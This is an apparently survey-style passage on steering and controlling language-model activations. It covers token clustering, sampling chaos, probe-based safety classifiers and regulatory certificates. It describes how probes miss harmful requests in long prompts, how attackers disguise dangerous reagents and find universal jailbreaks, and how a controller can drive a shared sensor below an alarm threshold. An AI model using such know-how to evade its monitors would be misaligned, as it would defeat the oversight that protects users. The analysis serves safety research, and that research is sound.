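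Tokens can take a very long time to merge into a single cluster. Those that start in separate groups first form separate tight clusters, which persist for a time that grows exponentially with β, the sharpness of attention. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) treats this delay as desirable, because a network loses most of its ability to express differences once its tokens form a single cluster. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds the same long-lived clusters when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, and argues that these clusters matter more than the final state at practical depths.

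The position of the normalisation step also affects how quickly tokens converge. In a symmetrical version of the model, the difference between tokens shrinks as exp(−2t) when normalisation follows attention, but only as 1/t² when it comes before, as in the GPT and Llama models. Convergence is slower in the second case because the vectors keep growing, so each new layer turns them less. A large λ in the skip connection has a similar effect.

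Rigollet reports that clustering also occurs in a trained network, ALBERT, where the tokens' directions become steadily more alike over 48 layers. But ALBERT is unusually close to the theory because it reuses one set of weights at every layer.

Three papers from 2026 show that whether tokens cluster depends heavily on the simplifying assumptions. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves a conjecture that tokens under causal attention end in at most two opposite clusters when the value matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues. In one counterexample with two tokens, about 38% of random starts ended with the second token away from both predicted positions. Another counterexample has a stable arrangement of three tokens at least 90 degrees apart. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, 2026) shows that randomness in the initial weights can prevent tokens from collapsing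 into one cluster. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) finds that training can make tokens separate again near the last layers.

| Result | Model in which the proof holds |
|---|---|
| A strong skip connection limits collapse | Attention or a recurrent block with normalisation, without feed-forward operations or gating |
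| All tokens eventually merge | One attention head with the simplest possible weights, continuous depth, no feed-forward operations |
| Tokens can stay apart | One causal head with the same weights at every depth, no feed-forward operations or position information |
| Random weights prevent a single cluster | Random value matrices, infinitely many layers |
| Training separates the tokens again | Noisy attention in the limit of many tokens, only the feed-forward part trained |

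None of these results predicts how many clusters a particular language model forms. They also concern the distance between tokens within one text, whereas a steering bound limits the distance between an activation and its target.

### Why sampling is the hard case

The dynamics from one token to the next include a jump, because a small error in the activations can change which token is sampled. Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.500 and "no" otherwise, and an error raises the probability of "yes" to 0.501. If the runs with and without the error use the same random number, they choose the same token 999 times in 1,000, and the error doesn't change the text. In the remaining case, the random number falls between 0.500 and 0.501, so one run continues from "yes" and the other from "no".

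No contraction factor describes token sampling, because an arbitrarily small error near the boundary between two tokens can produce a completely different word. If every token carried the same 0.1% risk of diverging, the disturbed and undisturbed texts would have only a 37% chance of still being identical after 1,000 tokens. Greedy decoding doesn't use a random number, but it has the same kind of boundary wherever two tokens tie for the highest probability.

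Two texts that differ in one word may still reach the same conclusion. A useful measure of stability would therefore compare meanings or distributions of texts. But meanings are hard to measure, and small errors in the token distributions can accumulate, as Rohatgi and colleagues showed with an example that uses three letters.

### Contraction measured in generated text

Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, measures distances between activations instead. Nine models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-3B, each continued 1,000 prompts by 1,000 tokens at nine temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1.5. Every ten tokens, the program recorded the activation at the next-to-last layer and scaled it to length 1. Horváth then averaged the distance d between 1,000 random pairs of runs from different prompts and fitted

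d(next) ≈ λ·d + ε,

where λ is now a contraction factor and ε is the part of the distance that each interval adds back. If λ is below 1, the distance settles at ε/(1 − λ).

| Model | Greedy: λ | ε | Settles at | Temperature 1: λ | ε | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.07 | about 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
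| Phi-2 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.16 |

The distances fell at first and then fluctuated around a level above zero. A higher temperature generally raised ε and, in several models, lowered λ. The lower λ is weak evidence of stronger contraction, because most of the data come from the level stretch after the initial fall, so λ mainly reflects how closely one fluctuation resembles the next. ε includes more than sampling noise. It is positive even under greedy decoding, because the paired runs began from different prompts.

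A simpler explanation for GPT-2's small distances is that nearly all its upper-layer activations point in the same direction regardless of the text. Horváth did not measure repetition or diversity in the output and warns that the text does not necessarily converge when the representations do. The fitted λ is also an average over pairs of runs, so it gives no guarantee for any single pair.

### Chaos when a model reads its own averages

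Removing the random choice of token doesn't make the loop stable. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studies a loop that feeds back a "soft token" instead of choosing a single token. The soft token is the average of all token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, weighted by the next-token probabilities. The prompt stays fixed and each soft token replaces the previous one, so the state is a single vector. Some recent reasoning methods also feed soft tokens back, but let the context grow.

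Jones follows two almost identical states and measures the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the distance between them grows. Jones classifies a loop as chaotic if the exponent is positive and the state shows no repeating cycle. At an exponent of 0.3 per step, a difference of one millionth grows to roughly 1 in about 46 steps.

Without steering, 11 of 14 models were chaotic at some temperatures. Steering widened the chaotic regions, even though the added vectors were at most 12% as long as a typical activation. The concept the vector represented did not cause this widening. In one scan of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 6.8% of the settings were chaotic with a vector for philosophical text, compared with 7.6 to 12.5% for three random vectors of the same length.

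When this happens depends on the derivative of the loop, which is the product of 1/T, the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities, and the network's own derivative. At a high temperature, 1/T is small. At a low temperature, the covariance is usually small because one token has nearly all the probability. Between these extremes, several tokens share the probability, and a slight change in the network's output can move the average embedding a long way. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, most of the growth that steering added came from this sharing of probability among tokens.

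Jones proves that the loop contracts above a certain temperature. For that model the threshold is at least 2,700, but chaos without steering appeared only at temperatures up to about 1.9. At one ordinary temperature, about 0.71, a computer-assisted proof shows that two attracting loops coexist. One repeats "is it", and the other repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". The starting state determines which one the model settles into, so the system cannot be contracting at that temperature.

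Even rounding errors can grow. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Chaos isn't always visible in the text, though. In 65 of 182 chaotic cases from another scan, the most probable token repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities kept changing irregularly.

Jones states that ordinary decoding is a different system because it chooses discrete tokens and its context grows. Direct tests found little sign of the same sensitivity in final answers. Under greedy decoding, regrouping the calculations changed 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to arithmetic problems, compared with 21% with soft tokens. The soft-token version, however, solved few of the problems. In three reasoning models that sampled normally, regrouping changed none of the 477 answers for which both runs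 finished within their token limits.

### From one pass to a whole answer

A steering bound limits the error c that one forward pass adds. To extend it to a whole answer, one also needs a factor λ for the token loop, so that

d(t+1) ≤ λ·d(t) + c.

With c = 0.01 and no initial error, the bound after 100 tokens is 0.10 for λ = 0.9, 1.0 for λ = 1 and 26 for λ = 1.05. The PID theorem, the Activation-LQR bound and the barrier Lyapunov filter all work across layers, and none of them gives a value for λ. The Activation-LQR bound, for example, depends on the deviation at the first steered layer. Each new token produces a new deviation there, and the theorem does not limit its size.

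A feedback controller, which measures every new activation, may stabilise a loop that would otherwise diverge. LiSeCo's limit on its probe reading holds for every prompt, so it applies again at each token whether or not the loop contracts. But the limit covers only the probe reading, so the rest of the state can still drift.

Checking stability one token at a time can also be too pessimistic. Jones found a loop of eight steps in which each step stretched small differences in some direction, by a factor of up to 21, but the full loop shrank every small difference. A proof of stability for text might therefore have to treat several tokens as one block, and if tokens are sampled, it would have to bound differences between distributions of continuations.

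### Stable but unsafe

Even a proof that the token loop contracts wouldn't show that its output is safe. Text stuck on "is it is it" is useless but stable, because the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. A story is unstable if changing one word changes the whole plot, though every version may be harmless. Jones didn't test any safety property and writes that instability "is neither misalignment nor evidence of it".

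Stability can also undo a controller's corrections. Suppose x measures how harmful a reply is and follows x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.5, which settles at 1. If a single correction lowers x to 0, x is back at 0.97 five steps later. A constant correction of −0.2 per step holds x at 0.6, but x returns to 1 once the correction stops. If a system has several stable states, a large enough correction can move the text to a different one, which may or may not be safer.

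## From a guaranteed score to safe behaviour

The theorems in the previous sections bound quantities such as a probe reading or the distance from a reference path. An operator usually wants to claim something about behaviour, for example that an assistant will not help anyone make a chemical weapon. Inferring the claim from such a bound requires five further assumptions, and there is evidence against each.

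### What a safety claim assumes

1. The mathematical model matches the network. Most steering theory treats a property as a direction, so a longer vector should produce more of the same property. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but add up to a vector for an unrelated one.
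2. The reduced state keeps what matters. A controller that reads one layer may miss information in the others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained probes to detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of a set of known attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more.
3. The sensor matches the property. Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests worked on short prompts but became unreliable on long ones.
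4. The property covers the harm. Attackers have told models to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings". A sensor that reads only the answer may correctly find nothing harmful in the words, because the harm depends on the question and answer together.
5. Inputs in deployment resemble those tested. Paid testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that unlocks most dangerous questions in a field, for an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers. Experts outside that programme then found some, with much effort and automated tools.

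If each of the five assumptions fails in at most 1% of conversations, all five hold in at least 95% of them. This bound applies only to ordinary users, because an attacker looks for conversations where an assumption fails.

### How much margin a sensor needs

A clearance margin like the one for barrier functions can compensate for sensor error if the error never exceeds a known limit η. Suppose a text is safe when its true score is zero or more, and η = 0.1. A controller that keeps the classifier's score at or above 0.15 then keeps the true score at or above 0.05. However, it may also reject safe texts with true scores of up to 0.25.

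A test set cannot establish η, because η is the maximum error over every state the controller might encounter, and a test set measures only how often errors occur. If 10,000 test texts produce no error above 0.1, we can say with 95% confidence that larger errors affect at most about 3 in 10,000 texts from the same source, but the test does not limit how large those errors can be. If scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, a harmful text that the classifier confidently rates as safe has an error close to 1. No usable margin covers an error that large, because the highest possible score is 0.5.

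New kinds of input can also increase the error, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found for long prompts. The simplest probe in that paper averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, which is above zero, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −0.99, and the probe misses it. The highest single score is 5 in both prompts, and the paper's MultiMax probe uses maximum scores instead of averages. It handled long prompts better, even though its training data contained none.

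Hostile users are harder to prepare for, because they search for inputs on which the sensor fails. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The Gemini researchers are less optimistic about probes. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they cite work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. The controller adds to the problem because it also searches for states that the sensor scores well, as in reward over-optimisation.

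Even a good estimate of η can go out of date. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that people's preferences drift, so a reward model fitted to last year's judgements may no longer measure what people want.

### When the steering vector misses

Even with a perfect sensor, a controller needs an actuator that moves the model in the intended direction. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether steering vectors do this for 50 behaviours, including double spacing, narcissism and imitating Marie Curie. They built one vector per behaviour from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100.

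As steering strength increased, expression of the trait rose and then fell for most behaviours, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

| Behaviour | Trait score with steering | Trait score with prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
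| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. The ranking of the categories is less certain than it appears in the table, because when they varied the steering strength, the characters reached higher peaks than the personality traits. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, and another might suit some behaviours better.

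Because of the inverted U, a feedback controller can push the steering strength α in the wrong direction. Suppose the trait score is 80 − 5(α − 4)², which peaks at 80 when α is 4, and the target is 75. A controller that raises α whenever the score is too low will settle at α = 3 if it starts below that. If it starts at α = 6, the score is 60, so the controller raises α, which lowers the score further and makes the controller keep raising α. The controller must therefore cap α below the peak, whose location varies by behaviour.

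Bas and Novak did not find an easy way to predict which vectors will work. The gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun's finding that vectors were more reliable when the two sets of activations were well separated. The two measures may differ, however, because a large gap between averages does not separate two sets if each is widely spread. More training examples did help, and allowed stronger steering before the text broke down.

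### Reducing the side effects

A steering vector also changes properties that nobody meant to change. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define this damage as the average squared change along all other feature directions. For an activation h and its steered version x, both scaled to length 1, the damage is

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where the matrix Σ records how costly a change in each direction is. Nobody can list all the features, so they estimate Σ from ordinary activations, which makes changes expensive in directions that the model uses heavily. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely x must align with the target direction and then searches for the x that does the least damage.

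Suppose h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the target direction is the first coordinate, and steering must raise that coordinate to 0.6. To keep the length at 1, at least one of the other two must shrink. Simple rotation shrinks both by a fifth, which gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If changing the second coordinate does 100 times as much damage as changing either of the others by the same amount, the total damage is 1.83. COAST leaves the second coordinate almost unchanged and reduces the third to about 0.53, which lowers the damage to 0.43.

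On Qwen2.5-14B, the measured damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks, so the measure does track lost ability. At the same rate of steering success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of an ordinary added vector, and it increased computation by at most 4%. A feature that matters only for rare, dangerous requests hardly appears in ordinary activations, so Σ counts disturbing it as little damage, which is a weakness for safety work. Designers can give such features more weight, but only if they already know about them.

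Another way to limit side effects is to choose the strength separately for each activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) records where activations lie for prompts that show the target behaviour and finds the region containing 95% of them. At each token, it applies the largest strength that leaves the activation inside that region, or as close to it as the steering vector allows. The method had the best average steering score on five of the six open models tested, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters. It also keeps activations near the kind of data a sensor can be trained on, which makes large sensor errors less likely.

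The effect of steering may still vary between prompts, whatever strength is chosen. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this variation geometrically. Each prompt has an ideal change, which leads straight from the current activation to one where the model expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector used in practice, averaged over many texts, points partly in this direction and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part mixes the target concept with others. It helps if the target concept dominates the mixture, and otherwise it delays or suppresses the effect.

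Gao and colleagues prove that the ideal change is enough to determine the size of the sideways part but not whether it will help. Different mixtures of concepts can produce the same ideal change, just as 7 + 3 and 4 + 6 both make 10. Experiments with 100 concepts on several models found the predicted structure. If the hypothesis is right, better averaging will not make a fixed vector reliable on every prompt. Feedback might still work, because a controller can apply a vector, measure the result and try another. However, the hypothesis assumes that each concept has a fixed direction, which is hard to reconcile with Hewitt's vector for four tasks.

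### What laboratories deploy

Laboratories' own documents mostly describe systems that detect and block. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes, which add almost no computation, detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* turned this into a full system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads the activations at every token and keeps a running average of its scores, so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.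 Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

Google DeepMind has likewise used its research to deploy probes in Gemini against cyberattack requests. Its paper studies probes that read the user's input and leaves probes that read the model's output to future work.

In control terms, these systems have an elaborate sensor and a very simple actuator, which either does nothing or stops the reply. A refusal needs no steering vector, so it avoids the side effects described above, but it cannot repair a reply that is mostly useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues suggest as future work that the classifier's signals could be fed into the sampling process, which would be closer to the controllers in the academic literature.

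Anthropic briefly planned to go further. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to the original text, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguard would make answers less effective without telling the user, through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors". Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

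After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours. In the revised *System Card* (2026), a classifier instead triggers a switch to an Opus model, and users can see when this happens. The episode shows a practical disadvantage of corrective steering, which is that users may never find out that an answer was quietly weakened, whereas they can complain about a mistaken refusal or rephrase the request. Anthropic also steers models in tests before release, for example to suppress a model's internal representation of being evaluated. Side effects there can distort test results but don't reach users.

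Academic experiments provide little evidence of how corrective steering would perform in such products. Most used open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and many activation controllers were tested on models below 15 billion. The experiments usually targeted toxicity, whereas the laboratories' classifiers are meant to detect help with weapons and cyberattacks. A toxicity test would easily miss accurate instructions for making a nerve agent if they were politely worded.

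### Several controllers at once

A deployed model could have a system prompt, a controller on its activations, another on its token probabilities and a classifier on its replies. Controllers that work well separately can fail when combined. Suppose two controllers each remove 110% of the error they measure at each step. Either one alone leaves −0.1 times the error, so the error quickly shrinks towards zero. If both act on the same measurement, they remove 220% and leave −1.2 times the error, so it grows at every step. If the second controller measures only after the first has acted, they leave 0.01 times the error.

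Amo Alonso and Pavone recommend coordinating the four axes with cascaded control, which avoids this by letting an inner loop settle before the loop around it acts. But a network has only a few dozen layers, so the inner loop may not have enough steps to settle.

Controllers can also interfere through their sensors. If a steering controller and an alarm use the same probe, the controller will hold the reading below the alarm's threshold even when the probe is wrong and the text is harmful. The alarm then adds no protection, so it needs a sensor that makes different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe and a separate classifier can differ in this way. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the probe and classifier together missed fewer attacks than either alone.

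Amo Alonso and Pavone concede several other difficulties. Control engineers did not develop their classical tools for states this large, and a controller uses computing time and memory that the model also needs. Existing controllers are also added to networks that nobody designed to be controlled. They write that the tools they present are, on nearly every axis, "the least powerful ones that already work".

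### Certificates for regulators

Amo Alonso and Pavone also think control theory could be useful in regulation. A benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of questions, and developers can overfit to it or game it. A sampled certificate, such as the one GenCtrl produces, comes with a confidence level and stated conditions. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose extending such certificates from single features to whole systems and requiring them before deployment. They argue that a regulator could start on this before the harder problems are solved.

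The argument is strongest as a case for requiring explicit conditions, which a regulator can check. But developers could game certificates too, by choosing easy prompts or a lenient sensor, or by repeating the audit until the model passes. If an unsafe model passes one audit by luck 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent audits. The regulator would therefore have to choose the prompts and the sensor, and count every attempt.

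Certifying a whole system would also require much larger samples. GenCtrl divides a single feature into perhaps 10 cells, and its formula requires at least as many dialogues as cells. Five such features certified jointly would have 100,000 combinations of cells, and so require at least that many dialogues from each opening.

Jailbreaks are the hardest case for this kind of regulation. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a June 2026 order from the US Department of Commerce that made Anthropic disable two flagship models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after evidence of a potential jailbreak. Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again. A certificate based on ordinary prompts could not have settled that dispute, because it doesn't cover rare attacks.
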